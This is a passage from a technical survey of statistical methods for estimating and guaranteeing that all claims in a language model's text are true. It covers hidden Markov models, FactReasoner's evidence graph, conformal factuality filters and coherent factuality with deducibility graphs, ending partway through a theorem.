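Fitting a Markov model of claims requires labelled passages with the claims in their original order. The simplest version estimates three rates: how often the first claim is true, how often a claim is true after a true one, and how often a claim is true after a false one. A logistic regression can instead predict whether a claim is true from its score and the previous claim's label. The probability that all the claims are true is the probability that the first is true, multiplied by the probability of each later claim being true after a true one.

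Fitting this model takes much less data than estimating each clean-prefix probability separately, because it uses every pair of neighbouring claims, including pairs from passages with earlier errors. But the model assumes that whether a claim is correct depends only on the previous claim. If passages also differ in their overall accuracy, it will underestimate the number of error-free passages.

In a hidden Markov model, an unobserved state persists for a while and then changes. Each state has its own probability of success, and a transition matrix gives the probability of moving from one state to another. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applied such a model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each language model answered reading questions in one continuous conversation and solved programming problems in another, so every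 task followed all the earlier tasks and answers.

The researchers chose the number of states by fitting the model to the first 70% of each sequence and calculating the probability it gave to the rest. They chose three states for Claude's reading and GPT-5.2's programming, and one state, which means independent outcomes, for the other two sequences. The evidence for three states is weak, because the held-out outcomes were only 1.24 times as probable with three states as with one for Claude, and 1.31 times for GPT-5.2.

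For Claude's reading, the three states had success rates of 95%, 16% and 66%, and the best state lasted 45 tasks on average. If θ_s is the success rate in state s and A_st the probability of moving from s to t, the probability of n successes in a row starting from s is

R_s(n) = θ_s × Σ_t A_st R_t(n − 1), with R_s(1) = θ_s.

From the best state, the probability of two successes in a row is 0.95 × 0.935 = 0.89. A hidden Markov model can therefore give the probability that all the claims are true. Averaged over reading and programming, the estimated probability of 20 successes in a row was 0.13 for Claude and 0.15 for GPT-5.2, but the researchers did not compare these estimates with how often 20 consecutive tasks succeeded.

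Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude from the hidden Markov model's wider intervals that assuming independence can make reliability estimates overconfident, but most of the extra width probably comes from estimating more parameters rather than from dependence between tasks. When they shuffled Claude's reading tasks at random, which should destroy any dependence on order, the interval widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. On simulated independent data, the model's interval was nearly six times as wide as a simpler model's.

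The method carries over to claims more easily than the numbers do. A researcher could fit the model to many short passages, restarting the hidden state at the beginning of each one. But a state that lasts 45 tasks would usually outlast a passage. At that rate, a passage of ten claims that began in the best state would have an 82% chance of staying in it to the end, so the model would be hard to distinguish from one with a fixed level per passage.

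A hidden Markov model also represents snowballing poorly, because a false claim is evidence about the current state but has no effect on later claims. The model assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the sequence. Researchers would have to check this assumption for each kind of text, because Chakrabarti found that errors became more common towards the end of answers, while *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic increase in another collection.

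### FactReasoner

A graph can represent relations between particular statements, such as a web page that supports three claims and contradicts a fourth. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses such a graph to check long answers. It splits an answer into claims and retrieves texts about each one from Wikipedia or Google. Each claim and each retrieved text becomes a variable that is either true or false. Claims start with a 0.5 probability of being true, and retrieved texts with 0.99.

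Next, a language model judges whether each text entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the probability p it gives to that judgement determines a set of weights:

| Text | Claim | Weight if the text entails the claim | Weight if it contradicts the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | p | 1 − p |
| True | False | 1 − p | p |
| False | True | p | p |
| False | False | p | p |

The probability of any combination of true and false statements is proportional to the product of its weights and starting probabilities. The probability of one claim is the sum of these products over the combinations in which that claim is true, divided by the sum over all combinations. With many statements there are too many combinations to list, so FactReasoner uses an approximate algorithm.

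In an example from Marinescu and colleagues, one text entails a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. Summing over the possible truth values of the texts gives a weight of 0.800 × 0.108 = 0.086 if the claim is true and 0.206 × 0.900 = 0.185 if it is false. The claim's probability is therefore 0.086/(0.086 + 0.185) = 0.32. Adding a third text that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59.

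FactReasoner's weights come from the language model's judgements, so it needs no labelled passages for fitting. Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. The simplest compares each claim only with the texts retrieved for it, the second compares each claim with every text, and the third also compares the texts with one another. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 70B. F1 combines precision and recall in finding supported claims, and the last column shows the average error in the share of supported claims.

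| Source | Method | F1 | Error in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | FActScore-style prompt | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Wikipedia | FactReasoner, own texts | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Wikipedia | FactReasoner, all texts | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | FactReasoner, all texts and their relations | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Google | FActScore-style prompt | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Google | FactReasoner, own texts | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Google | FactReasoner, all texts | 0.83 | 0.16 |
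| Google | FactReasoner, all texts and their relations | 0.83 | 0.16 |

The improvement with Wikipedia seems to come mostly from comparing each claim with more texts. Relations between the texts added nothing, and with Google's results the prompt did almost as well. A fairer comparison would give the prompt all the retrieved texts too. Comparing every claim with every text also takes a lot of computation. A biography with 31 claims and three texts per claim could need almost 2,900 comparisons.

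### Using the joint distribution

FactReasoner reports a marginal probability for each claim. Multiplying these to get the probability that all the claims are true would ignore the dependence in the graph. The graph also has no direct links between claims, though they would be easy to add. Suppose the Orrell biography says in one place that she died in 1944 and in another that it was 1951. The retrieved texts alone give these claims probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and a language model judges with p = 0.95 that they contradict each other.

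| Died in 1944 | Died in 1951 | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.024 | 0.046 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.304 | 0.587 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.114 | 0.220 |
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.076 | 0.147 |

The marginal probabilities are 0.63 for 1944 and 0.27 for 1951. Their product is 0.17, but the probability that both claims are true is 0.046, as the first row shows. For a longer passage, a program would add up the weights of all combinations in which every claim is true and divide by the total weight of all combinations. It could also estimate the probability of more than k errors by drawing combinations from the joint distribution and finding the share with more than k false claims.

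FactReasoner's current weights would make these results unreliable. The two weights for a claim add up to 1 if the text is true but to 2p if it is false, so each claim linked with p = 0.9 multiplies the odds that the text is false by 1.8. If a text entails ten such claims, its probability of being true would fall from 0.99 to 0.22, and each claim would have a probability of 0.59. The probability that all ten claims are true would be 0.08 under the joint distribution, while the product of the marginals would be 0.005. Replacing both weights for a false text with 0.5 would keep the text's probability at 0.99 and raise the joint probability of the ten claims to 0.35. FactReasoner only checks whether a claim's probability is above 0.5, so the problem doesn't necessarily affect its published results.

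Claims without evidence are another difficulty. In the Wikipedia test with Llama 3.1 70B, about nine claims per biography stayed undecided. If each has a probability of 0.5 and no links to the others, these nine alone would limit the probability that every claim is true to about 0.002. Starting each claim at its claim score instead of 0.5 would be more sensible.

FactReasoner's own passage score doesn't solve the problem either, because it would be the same for a passage whose claims are all certainly false as for one whose claims are all certainly true. The score averages −P log P over the claims, where P is a claim's probability. Marinescu and colleagues say that it becomes infinite when all claims are certainly false, but −P log P approaches zero as P approaches zero, and it is also zero when P is 1.

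Later systems use graphs to improve answers, not to score whole passages. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses FactReasoner to find claims with a probability of 0.5 or less, then has a language model rewrite the answer using the relevant texts. It also measures the improvement with FactReasoner, so a consistent error in FactReasoner could look like a successful correction. *ArbGraph* (2026) links claims from retrieved evidence by support and contradiction, and uses the graph to resolve conflicts between them.

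### A tree that gives an all-true probability

*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from one statement and builds a tree of related ones. A language model can split the statement into parts, suggest reasons for or against it, or propose corrected versions. The method treats a language model's confidence in each statement as a noisy sign of whether it is true, and estimates the noise from 120 labelled examples. Confidence was at least 0.9 for 65% of true statements and 32% of false ones.

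If the program splits a statement into parts, the statement is true exactly when all its parts are, so its probability is the probability that they are all true. But the researchers chose the dependence between the parts instead of estimating it. Before the confidences are taken into account, the tree gives the whole statement a probability of 0.5, however many parts it has. With ten parts, each has a starting probability of 0.75, and if the parts were independent, the probability that all ten are true would be only 0.06.

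This assumption leads to strange results for long passages. If every part has a confidence of 0.95 and we leave out the model's confidence in the whole statement, the tree gives a probability of 0.71 that two parts are both true, but 0.95 that ten parts are all true. The assumption could be reasonable for a sentence with two or three parts, but a passage's score should not rise just because the passage contains more claims that could be wrong.

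Hou and colleagues tested how well the tree ranked single sentences or short segments, not how well calibrated it was. With GPT-3.5 on science questions, the full method had an AUROC of 0.791, compared with 0.755 for the model's plain confidence. Splitting statements into parts without using the other two strategies lowered the AUROC to 0.679.

### Tests against whole answers

No published study seems to have fitted a joint model to claims in free text and compared its all-true probabilities with the share of passages that were actually free of errors. The closest test is the work by King and colleagues on agents, where success requires every smaller claim to be true. They also tried the tree from Hou and colleagues, but it needs training, so their finding in favour of the product does not cover it. Their results also allow a comparison of the average product with the actual success rate:

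| Tasks | Actual success rate | Average product, Qwen-3.8 27B | Average product, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office software) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| SkillsBench (long tasks) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

The products of GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence scores were too low on average. Positive dependence between claims would explain this, but so would scores that were too low for single claims. In one successful run that King and colleagues describe, the claims about the main task had confidences of 0.93 to 0.96, but the product for all the claims was only 0.58.

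A medical questionnaire gives the opposite result. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested whether language models follow the rules linking ten questions about the reliability of a clinical trial. The paper predicted how often each model would get all ten right by raising its average accuracy to the tenth power. The prediction for Qwen3 32B was 11.9% of trials, and the actual figure was 8.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the prediction was 89.4% and the actual figure was 89.0%. Llama 3.3 70B was predicted to get all ten right for 2.2% of trials but never did.

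The shortfall does not necessarily mean negative dependence, because the calculation assumes every question has the same accuracy. If eight questions had an accuracy of 0.90 and two had 0.44, the average would match Qwen's, but independent answers would all be right only about 8% of the time. A test of dependence has to use a separate probability for each question or claim.

### When the labels fail together

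A checker's errors can also depend on one another. Suppose claims are independent and 90% are true, but for 5% of biographies the checker reads a page about someone else with the same name and rejects every claim. The labels will then have a correlation of 0.31 within biographies, all of it due to the checker. If each biography has ten claims, a beta-binomial model that matches this correlation and the overall share of claims accepted predicts that 53% of biographies are free of errors. The true share is 35%, and the checker accepts all ten claims in 33% of biographies.

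Asking the same checker several times helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference. On the test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten judgements contained as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard method that treats repeated judgements as independent underestimated the models' total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set.

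Zhang and Martinez then used a beta-binomial model for the repeated judgements of each item. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in 31 of the 35 combinations where the checker was better than chance, compared with none for the standard method. But in simulations with a correlation of 0.75 between judgements, it underestimated a total error rate of 0.25 by about 0.10. Human labels for a tenth of the items greatly improved the estimated share of correct answers, but not the judgements of individual items. The model covers only repeated judgements of the same item, so it would not detect a checker that misjudges a whole biography because of one wrong page.

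Using a different language model as the checker is only a partial solution. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A checker that has the same errors as the model that wrote the passage will accept the resulting false claims, so the passage can wrongly appear free of errors.

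### New lengths, topics and language models

All three kinds of model can handle passages with different numbers of claims, but predictions for longer passages depend heavily on the assumed distribution of reliability. The earlier examples with a mean of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.2 show how much:

| Accuracy of passages | All-true probability, 10 claims | All-true probability, 30 claims |
|---|---|---|
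| 0.945 for nine in ten, 0.50 for the rest | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Beta distribution | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 1 for 64%, 0.72 for the rest | 0.66 | 0.64 |

A researcher with labels for only short passages would struggle to tell these cases apart. Length can also be related to accuracy, for instance if a language model writes more about people who are well covered in its training data. And a program that splits sentences more finely produces more overlapping claims, which raises the correlation without any change in the text.

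Correlations also depend on the mix of subjects, so a statistical model fitted to biographies of both famous and obscure people would overstate the dependence between claims for users who ask only about obscure people. A new language model may know different subjects or be less likely to follow one error with another, so researchers would need new labelled passages from it to check the old estimates.

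Those labelled passages also allow a simpler approach. If 57% of 300 passages contain no error, the 95% interval for that rate is about 51% to 63%. This estimate needs no model of dependence. A logistic regression could then predict whether a passage is free of errors from its average score, lowest score and number of claims. A joint model is worth the extra work only if it predicts this better on new passages, or if someone also needs the probability of several errors or wants to update the estimate after checking a few claims.

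## Filtering a passage with a statistical guarantee

A program can also use labelled passages to decide which claims to remove from a new passage, so that what remains is wholly true at a rate the user has chosen. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced this method, which they called conformal factuality, in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. It is based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that sets a threshold from labelled examples and needs very few assumptions about the data.

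### From nine labelled passages to a threshold

Suppose a researcher has nine labelled biographies and will accept 20% of filtered biographies containing a false claim. A program scores every claim in the nine biographies, then records V for each biography, the highest score of any false claim in it. If a biography has no false claims, V is 0. Removing every claim with a score at or below V would leave only true claims.

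Sorted from lowest to highest, the nine numbers might be

0, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.91.

With n labelled passages and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest number, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 0.72.

For a new biography, the program removes every claim with a score of 0.72 or less. The Orrell biography would lose claims 5, 7 and 8, about the doctorate, the moss and its name, and keep the other seven. A threshold of 0.75 chosen by hand would remove the same claims, but with no guarantee on the error rate. After the filtering, a language model merges the remaining claims into new text. The guarantee covers this text only if the model adds no claims.

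### The proof

Let V_{n+1} be the highest score of any false claim in a new passage that nobody has labelled. A false claim survives the filter exactly when V_{n+1} is above the threshold. If the passages are exchangeable, V_{n+1} is equally likely to take any place when all n + 1 numbers are sorted. It is at or below the threshold if it takes one of the lowest k places, so

P(no false claim remains) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

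In the example, the filter fails only if the new biography has the highest or second-highest number of the ten, which happens with probability 0.2. If no two numbers are equal, the probability that no false claim remains is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is not much stricter than necessary.

Passages are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. Drawing the labelled passages and the new one at random from the same collection makes them exchangeable. The proof needs no assumption about how the claims in a passage depend on each other, because the program reduces each passage to one number before comparing passages. A biography with eight false claims that share a cause and a biography with a single false claim each count once. The scores don't have to be calibrated either. The guarantee would hold even with random scores, though the program would then have to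 remove almost every claim.

Dependence between passages does matter. If all nine labelled biographies are about the same person and the new one is about someone else, the ten biographies are not exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Dependence between claims also affects how much text the filter removes. In both earlier sets of 100 passages, one claim in ten is false, and an accepted error rate of 21% gives k = 80. If the errors are all in 20 passages, the other 80 have V = 0, so the threshold is 0 and the program removes nothing. If every passage has one error, the threshold is the 80th smallest score among the 100 false claims, and the program removes every claim, true or false, that scores no higher.

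Lower error rates require more labelled passages. With nine passages and an error rate of 5%, k would be 10, which exceeds the number of passages, so the program would have to remove everything. That error rate requires at least 19 labelled passages.

### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee is an average over passages and may not hold for a particular one. The filtered Orrell biography still contains three claims with scores of 0.80, so if the scores are calibrated, the probability that all seven claims are true is at most 0.80. If the only dependence between the claims is that the birth and death years entail claim 10, that probability is 0.39. The filter can still meet its 80% target overall because the probability can be above 80% for other biographies. Similarly, an error rate of 20% could be the average of 5% for famous people and 35% for obscure ones.

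The guarantee also averages over possible sets of labelled passages, whereas most users would calibrate once and keep the threshold. If passages are independent and no two numbers are equal, nine labelled passages have about a one in five chance of giving a threshold at which fewer than 70% of later passages are error-free. With 500, the true rate of error-free passages would nearly always be within four percentage points of 80%.

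An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A program that deleted all the text in 80% of its answers and left the rest unchanged would satisfy an 80% guarantee. Even when some text remains, the filter may have removed many true claims, because the threshold has to be high enough to exclude false claims that the scorer rated highly.

The original results, now mainly of historical interest, give an idea of how much filtering removes. Mohri and Hashimoto filtered GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three collections, and themselves labelled the claims. They scored each claim based on how many of five further answers supported it.

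| Prompts | Error-free answers before filtering | Error-free answers after filtering | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search queries (Natural Questions) | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

For biographies, the filter usually shortened the answer instead of deleting it. It cut a paragraph about the activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore to his dates of birth and death, nationality, occupation and the region he came from. But for a Colombian high jumper, the filter removed every claim, and the system replied only that it was uncertain about the details.

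### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) showed that the average error rate can hide large differences. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write biographies of 8,516 people and labelled the claims with an automated version of FActScore. With a single threshold for everyone, the error rate was higher for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views.

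Nobody can guarantee a fixed error rate for every individual prompt without strong assumptions or nearly useless answers. Cherian and colleagues therefore guarantee it for groups of prompts that the user specifies in advance. They replace the single threshold with a function g of the prompt's features, such as its topic or the number of page views. To fit g, a program minimizes the sum over labelled passages of the pinball loss,

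ℓ(r) = (1 − α)r if r ≥ 0, and α|r| if r < 0,

where r is the passage's number V minus g. If α is 0.2, setting the threshold too low costs four times as much as setting it too high by the same amount. The best g is therefore above V for about 80% of the passages. If the features include an indicator for each group, this holds within each group as well as overall.

The new passage's V is unknown, so the program repeats the fit with different trial values for it. This step and a small random adjustment make the guarantee exact for exchangeable passages. On the biographies, the error rate was then close to its target at every level of popularity. The filter kept more claims about frequently viewed subjects than about rarely viewed ones.

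The second method fixes how much text survives and lets the error rate vary. In one example, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine. Filtering the answer at a fixed level of 90% removed almost all of it, while filtering at 63% kept nearly all of it. The method uses separate labelled passages to learn, for each prompt, the level at which at least 70% of the claims survive, then reports that level to the reader.

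The reported level estimates the all-true probability of the shortened passage without a model of the dependence between claims. Its guarantee is a form of calibration. For example, among similar prompts with reported levels between 70% and 80%, the share of error-free answers matches the average reported level. Cherian and colleagues tested this on several thousand medical questions, using 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing in each of 100 random splits. Reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the actual rates of error-free answers, and most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, often written by another language model, so a true claim missing from the reference could count as an error.

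A reader who learns that an answer has a 37% chance of containing an error might prefer a shorter, safer one. Better scores can reduce the need to choose between length and safety. Cherian and colleagues also trained a weighted combination of four scores to retain as many claims as possible, which raised the average share of claims retained from 24% to 39% at a fixed level of 90%.

The scores were worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones in biographies, so there the researchers bounded the probability of more than k false claims, with k = 3, instead of the probability of any. The same proof applies if V is redefined as the lowest threshold that leaves at most three false claims.

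### Many overlapping subgroups

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, tested whether the guarantee holds within groups of people, such as those who share a sex, occupation or nationality. They divided 8,541 people from Natural Questions into 77 overlapping subgroups, using attributes from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and pairs of these attributes. Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, both long since replaced, wrote the biographies. Liu and Wu used four-fifths of the people for calibration and the rest for testing.

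Across all the biographies, the standard method met targets from 50% to 90% almost exactly. Within subgroups, the rate of error-free biographies missed the target by up to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the score and the target. Some of this gap is sampling noise. In a subgroup with 50 test biographies and a true rate of 80%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 4.5 points.

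Liu and Wu tried two corrections. The first starts from the single threshold, finds the subgroup that misses the target by the most (giving more weight to large subgroups), and sets a new threshold for it from its own labelled biographies. It repeats this until the largest error stops shrinking. The second is a quantile regression, like Cherian and colleagues', with the claim scores and all the subgroup memberships as inputs. Both corrections reduced the average subgroup error for both models and all three claim scores they tested. The improvement was smaller than when they applied similar corrections to the calibration of single claims, perhaps because each biography provides many labelled claims but only one V.

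These corrections help only with groups that someone has defined. A biography of an obscure Welsh botanist could still have a much higher error rate than the average biography of a botanist or a Welsh person.

### Using more than the worst false claim

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, criticize representing each passage by a single false claim. If a scorer is badly wrong about one claim, that claim alone determines V and can raise the threshold for every passage.

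Their method adds claims in order from highest to lowest score, as long as the product of the scores stays at or above a threshold τ. In the Orrell biography, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.77, 0.65, 0.52 and 0.42, so a τ of 0.5 would keep five claims. A longer passage with the same mix of scores would lose a larger share of its claims.

Although the method multiplies scores, its guarantee does not require the claims to be independent. For each labelled passage, the program finds the lowest τ that leaves no false claims, then uses a quantile of these values as the threshold. If positive dependence makes the products too low, calibration produces a lower τ. Noh and colleagues assume independence only to calculate how many claims an ideal filter could keep. They also average scores from several language models and calibrate separately for each group. In their experiments, the method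 met its targets and kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal filters.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents before they answer, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested conformal filtering on such answers. They supplied the right reference text for each question, so failed searches could not affect the results. At strict targets, many filtered answers were empty or had too little information left to answer the question.

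They also tested the filter when the labelled passages differed from the new ones. When they calibrated it on labelled GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from smaller open models, the rate of error-free answers could fall below the target, particularly on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and the rate of error-free answers fell sharply. This test was severe because the replacements were meant to be hard to detect and the labelled answers contained none of them. Adding enough such claims to the labelled answers brought the rate back to the target but left many more filtered answers empty. The scores evidently did not separate the planted claims from true ones, so the filter had to remove both.

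Two studies measured how often filtered answers are empty. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a system that runs up to three searches, each based on what the earlier ones found. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini answered 60 questions from each of the collections HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. At a target of 95%, the filter kept 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any claims left.

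If empty answers count as successes, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers were error-free. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, only 72% of the answers that still had content were error-free. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers with content from 65% to 10%, but increased the share of those answers that were error-free only from 70% to 72%. In this case, the filter met its stricter target almost entirely by deleting whole answers.

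In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), Rehman and Yeh let the language model decide after each search whether to search again. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and the much newer GPT-6 Luna. At the 95% target, between 17% and 60% of answers had at least one claim left after filtering. The table uses their figures for GPT-6 Luna to estimate the outcomes for 100 questions. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

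| Questions | Target | Answers with only supported claims | Answers with an unsupported claim | Empty answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 90% | 71 | 9 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 35 | 2 | 64 |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 43 | 8 | 49 |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 15 | 2 | 83 |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 85 | 15 | 0 |
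| TriviaQA | 90% | 67 | 8 | 26 |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 49 | 2 | 49 |

Filtering reduced the number of fully supported answers in every case here, although in principle a filter can increase it by removing only the faulty claims. The remaining answers were often shorter. On HotpotQA, a 90% target was a reasonable compromise because it halved the number of faulty answers and removed about one in eight of the good ones. On Natural Questions, the 95% target removed nearly all the faulty answers but also more than three-quarters of the good ones.

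Two features of these studies probably made the losses larger. The claim score multiplied a document's similarity to the search query by its similarity to the claim, then took the highest result over all documents. This measures whether a claim is on the same subject as the evidence, so a false claim about the right subject can score highly. Each calibration set also had only 30 labelled answers. At a 95% target, k is then 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, and one unsupported claim with a very high score can leave most new answers empty. With 300 labelled answers, k would be 286, and the 14 highest numbers would not affect the threshold.

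In both studies, the model that wrote the answers also labelled the claims, and the guarantee is only as good as those labels.

### Guaranteeing a low share of false claims

Someone who can tolerate a few errors might prefer a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain. If at least 90% of filtered passages contain no false claims, this expected share is at most 10%, even if every claim in the other passages is false. But the share can also be 10% when every passage contains an error, as in the earlier set of passages with evenly spread errors.

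Mohri and Hashimoto also proposed an intermediate version, in which, with probability 1 − α, at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true. For biographies, they set this fraction to 70%. The filter then removed fewer claims, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small.

Limiting the expected share of false claims is harder mathematically than limiting the chance that a passage contains any, because removing claims can raise the share but can never introduce a false claim. Suppose a passage has four claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the middle two are true. As the program removes claims, starting with the lowest score, the share that is false goes from 1/2 to 1/3, back to 1/2, then to 1, and finally to 0 when no claims are left.

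Conformal risk control, the standard method for limiting an expected loss, assumes that a stricter filter never increases the loss. It picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on labelled data, which may be too low if a higher threshold does worse. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the strictest threshold and lower it only while every threshold along the way meets the target. Their guarantee also requires that replacing one labelled passage doesn't change the result much. On medical questions, their method controlled the share of false claims more tightly than existing methods and kept more of the true ones.

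*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) instead adds a safety margin large enough to cover every threshold that might be chosen. It filters image descriptions written by models that process both images and text. With 400 labelled images and up to 20,000 possible thresholds, it can guarantee with 90% confidence that the expected share of false claims is at most 17%, provided that the average share in the labelled descriptions after filtering is below about 5%. Here too, an empty description counts as having no false claims, so deleting whole descriptions can also lower the expected share.

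## When one claim rests on another

A filter can remove every false claim and still leave text that makes little sense, because it may also remove a true claim that a later one needs. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from a school word problem. John went to physical therapy twice a week for six weeks, for two hours at a time, at $125 an hour. A model worked out the cost in three steps:

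1. John went to therapy 6 × 2 = 12 times.
2. Each session cost 2 × $125 = $250.
3. So he paid 250 × 12 = $3,000.

A filter that judged each step by its own score removed step 2. Step 3 is still true, but nothing explains where the 250 comes from. In another example, the filter removed a calculation needed to simplify an equation but kept the simplified equation.

### Coherent factuality

Rubin-Toles and colleagues call a passage coherently factual if each claim follows from what comes before it. For claims y_1, …, y_n in order, the condition is that

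every y_i is deducible from y_1, …, y_{i−1}, X and C_true,

where X is the question and C_true is the set of facts that a solution may take for granted. This set depends on the question. A solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but a proof of that fact cannot.

A false claim fails this test because true facts don't entail it, and a true claim also fails if the steps leading to it are missing. The probability that a passage is coherently factual is therefore never higher than the probability that all its claims are true. The test doesn't require relevance, so a list of well-supported facts unrelated to the question would pass.

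Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately leave "deducible" undefined, though much depends on its meaning. Anyone who can multiply 2 by 125 could work out step 2 from the question, so a lenient reader might accept step 3 without step 2. In the experiments, human annotators decided such cases.

### Drawing the graph

A deducibility graph has a node for each claim and an arrow from each claim to the claims that rest on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims from which it can be reached by following arrows. In the therapy problem, arrows run from steps 1 and 2 to step 3, but not between steps 1 and 2. An ideal graph would also have a node for the known facts, and only well-founded claims would descend from it. A program with such a graph could delete all the other claims without statistics.

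In practice, GPT-4o draws the graph from the question and the list of claims. Unlike FactReasoner's graph, which links claims to evidence, it does not help to show which claims are true. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore ask only for an *approximate* deducibility graph. It must have no cycles and must meet two conditions for every set of claims that includes all its own ancestors:

- If the claims have any coherently factual order, every order that follows the arrows is coherently factual.
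- If they have no such order, adding more claims never creates one.

The definition allows unnecessary arrows, but if an arrow is missing, a claim can be kept without the claims it rests on. The prompt calls for arrows even where the reasoning is wrong, so a false conclusion stays connected to the mistake that produced it. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) uses a shorter prompt with the same two worked examples.

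The graph's arrows cannot show that a claim follows from either of two earlier claims. They can only mark one of the two as required, or both, so the filter may drop a claim that still has good support.

### Filtering with the graph

The program first gives each claim a risk equal to one minus its claim score. Rubin-Toles and colleagues based the scores on how many of five other answers contained the claim. The program keeps the claims whose risk is no higher than a given threshold, then removes any claim that has lost an ancestor. Raising the threshold from one claim's risk to the next produces a series of growing subgraphs, from the empty one to the whole passage.

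Risks can also take account of the claims that rest on a claim. In this version, called descendant weighting, the risk of claim v is

(1 − β) × (risk of v alone) + β × (median risk of the descendants of v),

with β = 0.5 in the experiments. The table applies it to the therapy problem with invented scores. Step 2 scores low because some solutions multiply 24 hours by $125 and never mention the cost of a session.

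| Step | Other answers containing it | Risk alone | Risk with descendant weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Twelve sessions | 5 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 2. $250 per session | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3. $3,000 in total | 4 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a filter without a graph keeps steps 1 and 3. With the graph, it also removes step 3, leaving only step 1, the number of sessions. With descendant weighting and the same threshold, it keeps all three steps, because confidence in the total raises confidence in the cost per session.

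The program uses labelled passages to set a risk limit, as in ordinary conformal factuality. For each labelled passage, it records r, the lowest risk threshold at which the remaining claims are not coherently factual. With nine labelled passages and an accepted error rate of 20%, the limit is the second-lowest r. For a new passage, the program outputs the largest subgraph whose risk threshold is below that limit.

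A simpler method, which Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tested, is to run the ordinary filter and then delete every claim with a missing ancestor. This tends to remove more claims than the target requires, because the second step also deletes some false claims that the filter's threshold already allowed for.

### Which half of the theorem needs a good graph

For n labelled passages and an accepted error rate of α, the theorem has two halves:

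1 − α ≤ P(the filtered passage is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

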